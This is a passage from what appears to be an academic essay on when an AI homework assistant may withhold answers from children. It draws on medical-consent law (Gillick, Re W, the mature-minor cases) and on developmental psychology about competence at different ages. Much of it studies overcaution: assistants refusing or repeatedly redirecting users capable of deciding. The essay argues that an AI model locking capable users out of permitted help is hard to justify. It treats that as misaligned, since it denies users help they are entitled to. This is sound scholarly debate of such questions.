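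In *Sailing alone*, Anderson and Claassen (2012) discuss teenage autonomy through the case of Laura Dekker, a Dutch girl who was 13 when she set out in 2009 to become the youngest person to sail around the world alone, which she achieved in January 2012. They say the case presents a demarcation dilemma. Treating like cases alike means letting a teenager do whatever she is competent to do, but this neglects childhood as a distinct stage of life that ends at a specific age. Anderson and Claassen respond by considering childhood as a whole "regime" of limited liability, parental supervision and some age-based rules, whose overall purpose is to give children a setting in which to develop autonomy. They conclude that there are good reasons not to let individual children qualify for adulthood by passing tests that ignore age.

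Anderson and Claassen's account gives critics of overrides a good argument. If restrictions on children exist to help them develop autonomy, a restriction that prevents them from practicing it works against its own purpose. But Anderson and Claassen do not think that every capable teenager should have an adult's freedom.

The best reply is that children can practice choosing without controlling every choice. Millum accepts that a child may need some opportunities to use a capacity, such as speech, to develop it, but thinks that few are probably necessary. An assistant that holds back the answers can still let the child decide which problem to try first, how big a hint to take and when to stop for the night. Children also learn from a bad result only if they can trace it to its cause, and most 9-year-olds will learn little about tonight's copying from a bad test three weeks from now.

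This reply is much weaker for the 15-year-old, who can make that connection and will soon have to organize their own studies. For most users that age, I think the objection succeeds against a firm refusal, but not against guided steps they can skip.

### Conditions for an override that builds autonomy

These replies justify only a narrow kind of override. First, the company has to name the skill it is protecting precisely enough that someone can test whether a child has gained it and a teacher can say what it leads to. "Finding a missing number by reversing the operation" is precise enough, but "critical thinking" is too vague.

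The override also needs an end date, because otherwise a rule that doesn't help the child learn could continue for years. Bagattini (2025) argues in *Leave them kids alone* that interference with children online must be transparent, open to challenge and limited in time. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree when someone has arbitrary power over them, but that interference need not make them unfree if they can hold the interferer to account. For homework, the limit might be one worksheet or a two-week unit on equations. After that, the assistant goes back to giving answers unless there is evidence that withholding them has helped.

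The assistant must explain the override to the child, as the UN committee also asks for restrictions on information. Psychology gives another reason to explain. Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2024) distinguish independence from acting willingly, and treat pressure as the opposite of acting willingly. A 9-year-old who understands why the steps come first may follow them willingly while still relying on help, but the same steps may feel like pressure if no reason is given. Millum similarly distinguishes putting someone off whisky with evidence about cancer, which is unobjectionable, from doing so by hypnotizing them without their consent.

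A child who knows the reason for an override can dispute it. Bagattini warns that a feedback form gives children no real check on power. A better check would be to let the child solve two of ten problems unaided and then receive the answers to the other eight.

Finally, the assistant should withdraw the override as the child's skill grows. Zhao describes scaffolding as support that builds on the knowledge and skills children already have. An assistant might work through the first missing-number puzzle with the child, give a hint on the next two and only check the rest. Because the override depends on one skill, the company does not have to decide whether the child is ready for adult freedom in general, a kind of test Anderson and Claassen reject. The end date applies even if the skill does not grow, because a child who has learned nothing from two weeks of withheld answers needs a different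 kind of help.

### The adult beginner

Suppose the 35-year-old evening student has never studied algebra and needs it to qualify as an electrician. The empirical premises could all be true of this student: algebra would open up a career, copying would not teach it, and guided steps would. The student may even need algebra more urgently than the 9-year-old, who has years of math lessons ahead.

The argument fails for the adult because nobody holds the adult's rights in trust. A trustee hands over control once the owner can use it, and an adult who decides not to learn algebra is using it. Millum imagines that Bailu asks to borrow Amitabh's pen. Amitabh refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow, but he agrees today, so Bailu may borrow it. Similarly, the evening student may regret copying the answers when the exam comes, but that later regret does not cancel tonight's request. The assistant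 can mention the exam and then give the answers.

Millum also uses the pen example to criticize Feinberg's argument about children. Respecting autonomy means respecting what autonomous people decide now, and a choice that a child may make in ten years is not a decision now. If Millum is right, a worksheet rule for the 9-year-old has to rest on the child's interest in learning algebra, which the adult beginner shares. The adult's present choice has an authority that the child's lacks, but the child's open future does not explain why. Competence or stage of life gives adults authority over children, and the open future is a reason to use that authority in particular ways. Millum adds that a child with some ability to think independently already deserves some respect for it, which puts the 15-year-old closer to the adult than to the 9-year-old.

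An adult beginner can still ask for the same arrangement in advance. Someone who left school after eighth grade, as the Amish teenagers in Yoder did, may have an especially strong claim to patient teaching at 35, but they are free to turn it down.

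## Choosing a test of capacity: lessons from medical law

If a child's competence affects how far adults may override the child, somebody has to judge it for each decision. Courts in England, the United States and Canada have worked on this problem for decades, mostly in disputes over medical treatment. The stakes were usually far higher than in a request for ten algebra answers. But the judges had to decide what a young person must understand and how sure others must be of that understanding, and a company writing rules for an assistant has to decide the same things.

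### Gillick competence and the Fraser guidelines

In December 1980 the British health department advised doctors that, in exceptional cases, they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, a mother with several daughters under 16, wrote to her local health authority to forbid this for her children. The authority replied that treatment was a matter for the doctor's clinical judgment, so she went to court to have the advice declared unlawful. She lost at trial, won on appeal, and finally lost by three votes to two in the House of Lords, in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985).

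The majority held that some children under 16 can consent to treatment. Lord Fraser thought it close to absurd to suggest that a 15-year-old could not agree to have a broken arm set. Under Lord Scarman's test, now called Gillick competence, a parent's right to decide on treatment ends when the child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to "understand fully what is proposed." Whether a particular child has reached that point is a question of fact.

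Full understanding is a demanding standard. Lord Scarman said that a girl who wanted contraception had to understand the doctor's advice and also be mature enough to weigh moral and family questions, the emotional impact of pregnancy and abortion, and the health risks of sex at her age. A doctor is unlikely to ask a 35-year-old to show all this before writing the same prescription.

The judges who had sided with Mrs. Gillick on appeal preferred a fixed line at 16, partly because it was certain. Lord Scarman agreed that certainty is useful, but replied that growing up is continuous and that Parliament should draw any rigid line. Both he and Lord Fraser adopted an earlier judge's description of parental custody as "a dwindling right," which starts with control and ends with little more than advice.

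Lord Fraser also set out when a doctor may give contraceptive advice or treatment without the parents' consent or knowledge. The doctor must be satisfied that:

1. the girl will understand the advice;
2. the doctor cannot persuade her to tell her parents, or to let the doctor tell them;
3. she is very likely to begin or continue having sex with or without contraception;
4. her physical or mental health is likely to suffer unless she gets the advice or treatment;
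5. her best interests require the doctor to provide it without parental consent.

Only one of these Fraser guidelines, the requirement that the girl understand the advice, concerns her capacity. The others concern her parents, her likely behavior and her welfare, so the guidelines are not the same as Gillick competence, though people often confuse the two. The guidelines were written for contraception and should not be applied word for word to homework. Lord Fraser's question about what the girl will do anyway is still worth borrowing, because a refusal does not protect someone who goes ahead regardless and ends up worse off.

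Under the guidelines, competence removes the parents' veto but does not entitle the girl to a prescription, because the doctor must still judge the treatment to be in her interests. Similarly, if a 15-year-old is capable of deciding about homework, a company can't withhold ten answers on the grounds that the user is unable to decide, but it isn't obliged to provide them.

### Accepting treatment and refusing it

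Gillick concerned girls who wanted something a doctor was willing to provide. It left open what should happen when a competent child refuses treatment a doctor recommends, and the English courts soon had to decide that question.

In *Re R (A Minor)* (1991), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a 15-year-old girl who could make rational, informed decisions only some of the time. According to One Pump Court's *Re R (A Minor) (Wardship; Consent to Treatment)*, an account by her father's barrister, she had run away from a children's home and attacked her parents. In the hospital she accepted sedatives but refused antipsychotic drugs. The judges held that a court could override her refusal.

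A year later, the Court of Appeal went further in *In re W. (A Minor)* (1992). W, a 16-year-old with anorexia, refused to move to a specialist unit. A 1969 statute already made her consent to treatment as effective as an adult's, but the judges held that it gave her no absolute right to refuse. The Independent's *Court can order medical treatment for minor* reported that irreversible harm to her health was imminent, and that parents as well as courts could consent to treatment a minor had refused.

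Lord Donaldson, who sat in both cases, explained the difference by comparing consent to a flak jacket that protects the doctor from being sued. The doctor needs only one, and a competent child, a parent or a court can each supply it. Treatment can therefore go ahead if the child agrees, and if the child refuses, the doctor may still get consent from a parent or a court.

Since *Re W*, English courts have claimed the power to override minors who have capacity (hard paternalism) as well as those who lack it (soft paternalism). The two are easy to confuse in practice. The judges in *Re W* also observed that anorexia can destroy the ability to make an informed choice, so they might have reached the same result on the narrower ground that W lacked capacity.

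*Can children withhold consent to treatment?* (1993), an article in the British Medical Journal, objected that a child of doubtful competence "will be found rational if he or she accepts the proposal." The best defense of the courts is that when a child accepts treatment, a doctor, and usually a parent, has independently reached the same conclusion, so a mistake in the child's reasoning is less likely to do harm than when the child refuses. This is a sensible reason to examine refusals more closely, but it does not show that a child who refuses understands less.

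A 15-year-old who wants an assistant to give only the homework answers, not guided steps, is like a patient refusing recommended treatment. The English cases give little support for insisting on the steps. The judges in *Re W* faced imminent and irreversible harm, and copying a worksheet causes no such harm. A company might compare an emergency to *Re W*, but not a homework request.

### Who makes the assessment

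Another dispute concerned who should apply the Gillick test. Quincy Bell, who had taken puberty blockers at 16 and later regretted the treatment, brought a case with the mother of another patient. They argued that nobody under 18 could validly consent to these drugs, so a court should approve every prescription. In December 2020 the High Court rejected the argument, but it listed eight matters that a child under 16 would have to understand. It added that a child of 13 or under was highly unlikely to be competent to consent, and it was very doubtful about children of 14 and 15.

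The Court of Appeal reversed this in *Bell v Tavistock* (2021), without deciding whether the treatment was wise. It held that under *Gillick*, clinicians, not courts, assess competence, and that the High Court was in no position to generalize about what people of different ages can understand without a particular patient before it. It also objected that the list came close to a script for clinicians and that some of its items were disputed. For example, a child had to understand that the "vast majority" of patients on puberty blockers go on to cross-sex hormones, but the clinic's evidence was only that more than half do.

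This is an awkward precedent for companies. A company that writes a policy is much like the High Court, because it makes rules in advance for users it has never met. If it wrote its own list of things a user has to accept, the list might include the claim that copying teaches nothing. But a student who has already mastered the topic may lose nothing by copying, so a 15-year-old who disputes the claim could be right. A test that fails them for disputing it measures whether they agree with the company.

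### Mature minors in North America

American and Canadian courts reached similar ideas through the mature-minor doctrine, which lets some young people make medical decisions after showing maturity. The Supreme Court of Tennessee's *Cardwell v. Bechtol* (1987) shows how ordinary the evidence of maturity can be. Sandra Cardwell was 17 years and 7 months old and had persistent back pain. After seeing the family doctor for a sore throat, she decided on impulse to visit an osteopath who had treated her father. He manipulated her neck, spine and legs for about 15 minutes, and she paid $25 with one of her father's signed blank checks. Within hours she could not walk unaided, and she later needed surgery. She and her parents sued, arguing in part that the osteopath had never obtained parental consent.

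The court held that a jury could reasonably find her own consent sufficient. She had good grades, had driven since she was 16, and had used her father's checks responsibly since she was 14. The court also considered the Rule of Sevens, an old common-law guide under which children under 7 have no capacity. From 7 to 14 the law presumes they lack it, and from 14 it presumes they have it, but evidence can overturn either presumption. Parental consent remained the general rule. The judges did not treat her impulsive visit or the painful result as proof that she had been unable to decide.

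This combination of age and evidence suits an assistant better than a fixed age cutoff. Age determines the initial presumption about capacity, and what the young person says and does can change it. The assistant would initially presume that the 9-year-old with the worksheet lacks capacity and that the 15-year-old has it.

Cardwell had accepted treatment, but in *In re E.G.* (1989), a 17-year-old with leukemia refused blood transfusions on religious grounds, with her mother's support. The Supreme Court of Illinois held that a mature minor can refuse even lifesaving treatment if the evidence of maturity is clear and convincing. A judge must also weigh the refusal against other interests, including the preservation of life. If E.G.'s mother had wanted the transfusions, that would have counted heavily against the refusal.

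In *A.C. v. Manitoba (Director of Child and Family Services)* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of a younger patient. A.C., a devout Jehovah's Witness with Crohn's disease, was 14 years and 10 months old and had signed a directive refusing blood under any circumstances. When internal bleeding put her health and perhaps her life at risk, a judge ordered transfusions under a Manitoba statute. The statute let courts order treatment in the best interests of patients under 16, but presumed that older patients should decide for themselves.

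The Supreme Court upheld the statute by reading "best interests" as a sliding scale. The more mature the young person, the more weight a judge must give their views, and the graver the possible harm, the more closely the judge must examine their maturity. The judge should consider whether the young person can appreciate the consequences, whether their views are stable and reflect their core values, and whether family, friends or illness have affected their independence. A judge who finds the young person mature enough ought to respect their views. In *Body Blow*, Harmon nevertheless describes A.C. as a mature minor whom the authorities forced to accept treatment.

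Earlier Canadian decisions suggest that judges do not always assess maturity separately from outcome. The Supreme Court of Canada recounts that an Ontario judge allowed a 12-year-old with leukemia to refuse chemotherapy and transfusions when the odds of a good result were only around 30 percent. An Alberta judge overruled a 16-year-old's refusal of treatment because it carried a risk of death, although the patient's intelligence and thoughtfulness were not in question. It is hard to believe that the 12-year-old had the greater capacity. The Supreme Court explained that when Canadian courts upheld a refusal, they had accepted that it was consistent with the child's best interests.

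### Whether the standard should rise with the risk

In *Deciding for Others* (1990), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a threshold that rises with the risk. They argued that a judgment of competence determines whether a person makes a decision or someone else makes it for them. A low standard lets more people harm themselves, while a high one takes decisions away from more people who could have made them. The best balance depends on how much harm a bad choice would do.

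On this view, someone who agrees to have an inflamed appendix removed needs only a rough grasp of what will happen, since the operation is fairly safe and the alternative may be fatal. Someone who refuses has to show much better reasoning. Buchanan and Brock wanted doctors to use the risk to decide how well the patient must reason, and then to judge the reasoning rather than whether the choice was correct. They particularly worried that children "may give inadequate weight to the effects of decisions on their future interests."

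The objection that ability does not vary with the stakes applies here too, since a patient understands appendicitis equally well whether they accept or refuse the operation. Buchanan and Brock could reply that refusing is a harder decision because it has worse consequences to think through. But a patient also needs to know those consequences to give informed consent to the operation. So critics suspect that the refusal is really overridden because it is dangerous, and that calling the patient incompetent only makes the override look less paternalistic.

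The Canadian judgment suggests a solution, which is to scrutinize a person's ability more closely as the stakes rise. The ability required can stay the same while the evidence for it has to be stronger. An examiner might want to see the cooking student make thirty omelets before awarding a place at chef school and only two before letting the student make breakfast, without supposing that the student's skill has changed. The Illinois requirement of clear and convincing evidence works similarly.

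This version is better for an assistant because it requires the company to find out more when the stakes are high and doesn't let it redefine the user as incapable. It also requires the company to accept the result, so a 15-year-old who has answered a reasonable question well should get the same response whether they chose the lesson or the answers. This version cannot justify *Re W*, where the judges claimed the power to override a refusal however good the evidence of competence. Anyone who defends that power needs a different argument, such as Franklin-Hall's view that a young person's stage of life matters in its own right.

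### Questions about a request

The cases suggest a short set of questions that an assistant could use to assess a request. It can answer most of them from the conversation and should rarely ask the user more than one.

1. What exactly is the user deciding?
2. Does the user understand what they would gain and lose, whether or not they agree with the company about it?
3. Can the user relate this to their own situation?
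4. Is the choice steady and their own, or the product of panic or somebody else's pressure?
5. How serious and how lasting would a mistake be, and so how much evidence of capacity is enough?
6. What will the user probably do if the assistant says no?
7. Would the same evidence have been enough if the user had accepted the assistant's suggestion?

Suppose a 15-year-old types "just give me the answers to these ten algebra problems" the night before the work is due. The user is only deciding to skip one evening's practice, and a mistake would be small and easy to repair because they could still work through the same problems on Saturday. Under the Rule of Sevens, a 15-year-old is also presumed to have capacity. The assistant should therefore need very little further evidence, and might simply ask whether the problems are practice for a test.

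Suppose the user replies that there is a test on Friday and that they will practice on Thursday. The plan may be optimistic, but it shows that they understand copying means missing practice and have planned for that, so they have the capacity to make this decision. If they instead reply that copying the answers will be enough to pass the test, they have probably made a factual mistake. The assistant can explain in a sentence that the test will contain different problems and let them choose again. In *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) recommend a similar use of language models in hospitals, where tailored explanations could help young patients develop and demonstrate their capacity to decide.

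Third, the user may ignore the question and type "just send them." This shows neither capacity nor a lack of it, and tired adults reply the same way. With so little at stake, the presumption of capacity should hold. If the assistant refused, the user would probably turn to another app.

After that, the assistant should drop the subject. Allen and colleagues warn that repeatedly prompting a patient to reconsider a refusal would probably be coercive, because software can keep asking until the patient gives in. A 15-year-old who has to decline the lesson five times before getting an answer faces the same pressure, though over something much less important.

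Different facts would change the assessment. If the same user has asked for ready-made answers every night for a month, they may in effect be deciding not to learn the subject, and the assistant has reason to ask how they plan to handle the exam. If they mention that an older student is making them do these problems, the choice may not be their own. If the 9-year-old makes the same request, the presumption is that the child lacks capacity. The child could overturn it by explaining what the worksheet is for and why they can do without it, though few 9-year-olds would.

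### What a clinician has that an assistant lacks

A clinician who meets a patient can notice a long hesitation or a parent who answers every question, but an assistant sees only typed words, which an older brother may have written. Allen and colleagues say that language models' limited understanding of context is a particular problem in pediatrics, where family relationships and emotional states play a large part in decisions. They leave the assessment of capacity to clinicians and would require a human to review each consent conversation. No company could have a person review every request for homework help.

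Clinicians can also draw on the patient's history. The jury in *Cardwell* heard evidence of three years of responsible check-writing, and the Canadian judges allowed for evidence from adults who know the young person. An assistant that keeps a memory of earlier conversations has some history, but only of what the user chose to type. For example, it may have a record of fifty requests for answers but none of the practice the student did on paper.

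Meeting the patient does not guarantee a careful assessment. The osteopath who treated Sandra Cardwell had known her for a few minutes and assumed that she was an adult. His judgment was legally tolerable because he had to defend it before a jury. Lord Scarman trusted doctors with the Gillick test partly because a doctor who abused it would face severe professional penalties. The Court of Appeal relied on the same safeguard in *Bell*, noting that clinicians are regulated and can be sued for treating someone without informed consent.

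A careless doctor can be struck off the medical register, but an AI assistant can't. A user may be able to complain to the company or sue it, but the employee who wrote the rule never met the user and may never learn that it led the assistant to misjudge them. The assistant can also repeat the same error in thousands of conversations, whereas a doctor judges one patient at a time.

These differences matter most when the assistant concludes that a user lacks capacity. If it wrongly decides that the 15-year-old has capacity, the user loses an evening's practice. The harm from the opposite mistake depends on what the assistant does next. Starting with guided steps that the user can skip does little harm. Locking the user out of the answers for the night is harder to defend when nobody has met the user or will have to answer for the mistake.

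## Deciding at which ages the rule should change

The ages in the legal cases came mostly from statutes and custom. Psychologists have measured the abilities used in making decisions and found no single age at which they all mature. By about 14, young people seem to reason about medical treatment as well as adults do, but they keep getting better at resisting temptation into their twenties. The age at which a company should change its rule therefore depends on which ability a user needs to decide about ten algebra answers.

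### Reasoning about treatment and research

Weithorn and Campbell (1982), in *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions*, gave 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 hypothetical medical decisions and scored their answers against four legal standards of competence. One question, which *Child's assent in research* reproduces, was what happens if a person taking insulin misses an injection. The 14-year-olds did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds were worse at understanding the information and reasoning about it, but no worse at reaching a reasonable preference. A 9-year-old may therefore make a sensible choice about homework without being able to explain it, and would fail a test that required an explanation.

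Hein, Troost and colleagues (2015), in *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research*, studied a real decision, whether to join a clinical study. They interviewed 161 eligible patients aged 6 to 18 in Dutch hospitals. The interview takes 15 to 20 minutes and covers the four abilities that make up capacity. Three experts rated each interview, and a child counted as competent if at least two of them judged the child so.

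By this standard, 100 of the children were competent and 61 were not. The competent children averaged 12.4 years old and the others 8.9. Age explained about 56 percent of the variation in the experts' verdicts and intelligence another 13 percent, while experience of illness explained almost none. From the same sample, the team estimated that children older than 11.2 are generally competent to make such a decision and that those younger than 9.6 are not. In a companion paper, *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015) recommended asking both the child and the parents for consent from the age of 12, and assessing children between 10 and 12 individually.

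These results do not show that 12-year-olds decide as well as adults, because the sample included no adults and the experts decided how much competence was enough. Parents considered 33 of the 61 children whom the experts judged incompetent to be competent. The experts also judged 75 percent of children who agreed to take part to be competent, but only 55 percent of those who declined. Differences in age and intelligence may account for most of that gap, but it would also be expected if assessors partly treated agreement as a sign of competence.

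Other evidence of this kind is scarce. *Why is it hard to make progress in assessing children's decision-making competence?* lists only two earlier studies of consent that covered all four abilities. One was on adolescents with and without anorexia, and the other was on a small group of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

### Standing trial

*Juveniles' Competence to Stand Trial* (Grisso, Steinberg and colleagues, 2003) compared 927 Americans aged 11 to 17 with 466 aged 18 to 24. About half of the participants were in juvenile detention or jail. They answered questions about how trials work, which facts would help a defense and how all this applied to their own situation. The researchers counted participants as significantly impaired if they scored at least 1.5 standard deviations below the average for adults presumed competent.

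Thirty percent of 11- to 13-year-olds were significantly impaired in understanding, reasoning or both, compared with 19 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds, 12 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds, and 12 percent of adults. Impairment also varied with intelligence, and more than half of 11- to 13-year-olds with IQ scores between 60 and 74 were significantly impaired.

The researchers also described a suspect under police questioning and asked what the suspect should do. About half of the youngest group recommended confessing, compared with a fifth of the adults. Support for accepting a plea deal fell from 74 percent in the youngest group to 50 percent among adults. Younger participants were thus more willing to go along with authority. A 12-year-old who accepts an AI assistant's guided steps without protest may likewise be complying without having weighed the offer at all.

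### Cold and hot decisions

A family that reads about a clinical trial and discusses it for a few days is making a cold decision, a calm one with time to think. People make hot decisions under emotion, time pressure or peer influence. Hein and colleagues point out that their findings concern cold decisions, and that a child who can decide about a trial may still cope badly with traffic or a quarrel with friends.

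*Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared the abilities behind both kinds of decision in 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 from 11 countries, including China, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. The researchers measured cognitive capacity with tests of memory and verbal fluency, such as repeating digits backward. They defined psychosocial maturity as the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations. Its measures included a questionnaire about resisting friends' influence, a gambling game with some losing decks, and how long people paused before their first move in a puzzle.

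Icenogle and colleagues found that in nearly every country they studied, cognitive capacity rose steeply from the age of 10 until about 16 and then leveled off. In the sample as a whole, psychosocial maturity rose steadily and reached adult levels only after 18, but it leveled off during the twenties in the United States, declined after the mid-twenties in Colombia and showed no significant change with age in Jordan or Kenya. They proposed a legal age limit of 16 for situations where time pressure, strong emotion and coercion are unlikely to interfere with judgment, and a limit of 18 or later for situations where immaturity might interfere with it.

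Their fourth measure of psychosocial maturity was delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. Researchers offer people a smaller sum now or a larger one later, and vary the amounts until the person has no preference. Someone who would accept $600 today in place of $1,000 in a year discounts the future more steeply than someone who would accept no less than $900. Copying homework involves a similar choice, because the student gains free time tonight but does worse on the exam later.

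The psychologist Laurence Steinberg, who worked on both the trial study and the 11-country study, also led a 2009 study of delay discounting among Americans aged 10 to 30. Younger adolescents were more willing than people of 16 and over to take a smaller, earlier reward. So on the measure that most resembles copying, the important change came before 16. On a broader set of psychosocial measures, however, Steinberg's group found that 18- to 21-year-olds were still less mature than people of 26 and older, according to Medical Xpress (2009).

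The largest of these data sets concerns executive functions, which include planning, holding information in mind and suppressing an automatic response. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American samples, with 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 and 17 different tasks in total. Performance improved quickly between 10 and 15, more slowly until 18, and settled at adult levels between 18 and 20. On average, more than 95 percent of the improvement in accuracy came before 18. This counts against the popular idea that self-control is still developing until 25, at least for decisions made calmly, since the tasks were emotionally neutral.

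### The dual-systems account

Psychologists often explain the gap between cold and hot decisions with the dual-systems account, also known as the maturational imbalance model. As *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* describes it, the brain regions that drive reward-seeking mature earlier than those that control impulses. In a calm setting, a 16-year-old's weaker impulse control is good enough for them to reason much like an adult. An exciting reward or an audience of friends strengthens the impulse, and control may then fail, so a teenager can take a risk they understand.

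The account has some experimental support. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by Margo Gardner and Steinberg in which people played a driving game alone or with others their own age. People took more risks when they were with peers, and the effect was larger for teenagers than for adults. The 11-country results fit the idea that control develops slowly, but they do not show a dip in mid-adolescence. Psychosocial maturity rose from age 10, so 10-year-olds had less of it on average than 15-year-olds.

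Critics doubt that the account can guide rules about individuals, because people of the same age vary so much. In the 11-country sample, age explained only about 9 percent of the variation in psychosocial maturity. Physical development is no better a guide. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* found that adolescents with more mature skeletons had better working memory than others of the same age. But *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index*, which followed 141 young people through adolescence, links advanced puberty in boys to weaker inhibition and more risk-taking. A boy who develops early might therefore have better working memory than his classmates but weaker inhibition.

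Laboratory tasks may also be a poor guide to everyday choices. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found that people's scores on different measures of executive function had an average correlation of only about 0.26. A score that only weakly predicts performance on another task is unlikely to strongly predict whether a student starts an assignment before ten at night. The measures of hot decision-making in the 11-country study are further limited because staff tested participants individually in a two-hour session, without friends watching or homework due in the morning.

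A third criticism is that risk-taking can be useful. Daniel Romer, Valerie Reyna and Theodore Satterthwaite argued in 2017 that much of it is exploration that gives adolescents experience they cannot get otherwise, and that dangerous impulsiveness is typical only of a minority with weak control. On this view, a 15-year-old who copies one worksheet to see what happens may be learning how to study. This is plausible, but copying is a bad experiment because the full marks it first produces are misleading.

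I think the dual-systems account still holds as a description of averages, despite these objections. It gives a company some reason to treat a rushed request differently from a calm one, but very little reason to conclude that a particular 15-year-old lacks self-control.

### How age cut-offs misclassify people

People of the same age vary so widely that the distributions for different ages overlap, and any cut-off will put some people on the wrong side. In the trial study, a rule that nobody under 16 was competent to stand trial would exclude the 81 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds who showed no significant impairment in understanding or reasoning. It would also accept the 12 percent of adults who were significantly impaired.

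The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an assistant has 400 users, 100 each aged 9, 13, 16 and 20. Ten of the 9-year-olds, 40 of the 13-year-olds, 70 of the 16-year-olds and 80 of the 20-year-olds can properly judge whether to take a homework shortcut. The company gives plain answers only to users at or above a certain age.

| Youngest age given answers | Capable users held back | Incapable users given answers | Total misclassified |
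|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| 16 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 20 | 120 | 20 | 140 |

A cut-off at 16 produces the fewest mistakes, though it still misclassifies one user in four. Whether it is the best choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose holding back a capable user is twice as bad as giving answers to an incapable one. Counting each capable user who is held back as two mistakes gives totals of 130 for a cut-off at 13, 150 for 16 and 260 for 20, so the company should choose 13. If giving answers to an incapable user is twice as bad, the totals are 230, 150 and 160, and 16 remains the best choice.

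Better psychological data would improve estimates of how many users are capable at each age, but it would not settle how bad each mistake is, which depends largely on the type of override. A company can start with guided steps that users can skip up to a fairly high age, but it should stop refusing requests outright at a lower age. One assistant may therefore need several age cutoffs, and ending every protection at the same age would be hard to justify on this evidence.

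### Shortcuts in the afternoon and at midnight

Choosing how to study on a calm afternoon is a cold decision. The student can ask what the test will cover, look at the rest of the week and change the plan tomorrow. Asking for ten answers at midnight, with the worksheet due in the morning, is closer to a hot decision, because the student is tired, worried and short of time. The comparison with risky driving is loose, though, because the student is alone, with no one watching, and getting algebra answers isn't exciting.

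The midnight request may still be the right one, for example if the student has practiced all week and needs the sleep. The research is only about how well people at each age are likely to weigh the choice.

| Age | Predicted judgment on a calm afternoon | Predicted judgment at midnight before a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Can express a sensible preference, but usually weighs later costs poorly | Poorer still |
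| 13 | Often good enough for a simple choice, though below the adult average | Clearly worse than in the afternoon |
| 16 | Close to an adult's | Somewhat worse than an adult's |
| 20 | An adult's | Slightly worse than that of someone in their late twenties |

The afternoon predictions are safer. Most of the Dutch patients over 11 could decide whether to join a drug trial, which is harder than deciding how to do a worksheet. The prediction for 13-year-olds is less certain, since the American court study found significant impairment in 30 percent of those aged 11 to 13. But few children have the knowledge of courts needed to understand a trial, whereas a 13-year-old has had years of experience with homework.

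None of these studies tested the predictions directly, because none offered people a choice between homework answers and a lesson. The midnight predictions also depend on the guesses that a deadline impairs judgment the way peers do and that it impairs a 13-year-old's judgment more than a 20-year-old's. If lateness and worry impair everyone's judgment equally, a company would have a reason to respond differently at midnight, but no reason to add a midnight rule for the young.

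Recent work on AI has not filled this gap. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) consulted companies, researchers and young people about chatbot users aged 13 to 18. Product teams repeatedly asked when an assistant should answer directly and when it should guide users toward their own reasoning. The experts thought that adolescents need practice in tolerating frustration and thinking independently, and they had more confidence in assistants that have a clear purpose and support users' skills than in ones that act like companions. These views are informed opinion rather than measurements of self-control. The report focuses on emotional reliance and acknowledges that research on chatbots' effects lags behind their use.

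A company could test the midnight predictions itself by asking volunteers of different ages on a Sunday afternoon how they want the assistant to handle late-night requests for answers that week. It could then record what they actually ask for at night. If 13-year-olds abandon their afternoon choice much more often than 20-year-olds do, that would support the dual-systems prediction. The company would also have to ask volunteers the next day why they changed their minds, because some will have had good reasons, such as an unexpected second assignment.

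Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports changing the rule for calm decisions at two ages. At around 12, a company can stop presuming that a child can't choose how to study, and from about 16 it can treat the choice much like an adult's. The common-law presumption of capacity at 14 is a reasonable compromise for a company that wants only one age. No age stands out for the midnight request, but a 16-year-old can decide in the afternoon what the assistant should do at midnight, just as the evening student could ask it on Sunday to withhold answers on weeknights.

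## Judging how far children believe what an assistant says

Even preschoolers are selective about whom they believe, and adults are often less careful than one might expect. This weakens one possible reason for a company to protect children more than adults, which is that children may trust an assistant too much and make choices based on false beliefs.

### Selective trust

Selective trust is the tendency to believe people who have been right before over people who have been wrong. In the standard experiment, two speakers name things a child already knows, such as a ball, and one of them gets the names wrong. The speakers then give different names to an object the child has never seen, and the researcher asks the child what it is called.

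*Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments with 119 preschoolers. The 4-year-olds sought and accepted information from an accurate speaker over an inaccurate one, but the 3-year-olds did not. Both age groups trusted a knowledgeable speaker over an ignorant one. Pasquini and three colleagues (2007) found that 3-year-olds mistrust anyone who makes a single error, while 4-year-olds track how often each speaker is wrong.

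The method works only because the child can already recognize a ball. A 9-year-old who can solve the first two puzzles on a worksheet could test an assistant in the same way, but a child who cannot solve any of them could not use this method to check whether the assistant's answers are right.

### Machines as informants

Later researchers replaced the speakers with machines. In 2020 the psychologists Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman found that 3-year-olds preferred a robot that had named things correctly to one that had not, but only if the robots looked somewhat human. Neuroscience News' *Kids’ Trust in Robots vs Humans* describes a similar study of children aged 3 to 5. The younger children accepted information more readily from an inaccurate person than from an inaccurate robot, and the older ones distrusted both.

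In a 2022 study, Lauren Girouard-Hallam and Judith Danovitch found that 7- and 8-year-olds favored a voice assistant for facts, such as what an animal eats, and a person for personal information. Published summaries conflict on whether 4- and 5-year-olds also preferred the assistant for facts. In *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions* (2025), Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch asked 164 children aged 7 to 10 whether Google or a person would better answer questions about the past, present and future. Children of all these ages tended to favor Google for questions about the past. Older children favored it more than younger ones did for questions about the present and future, but this does not clearly show better judgment.

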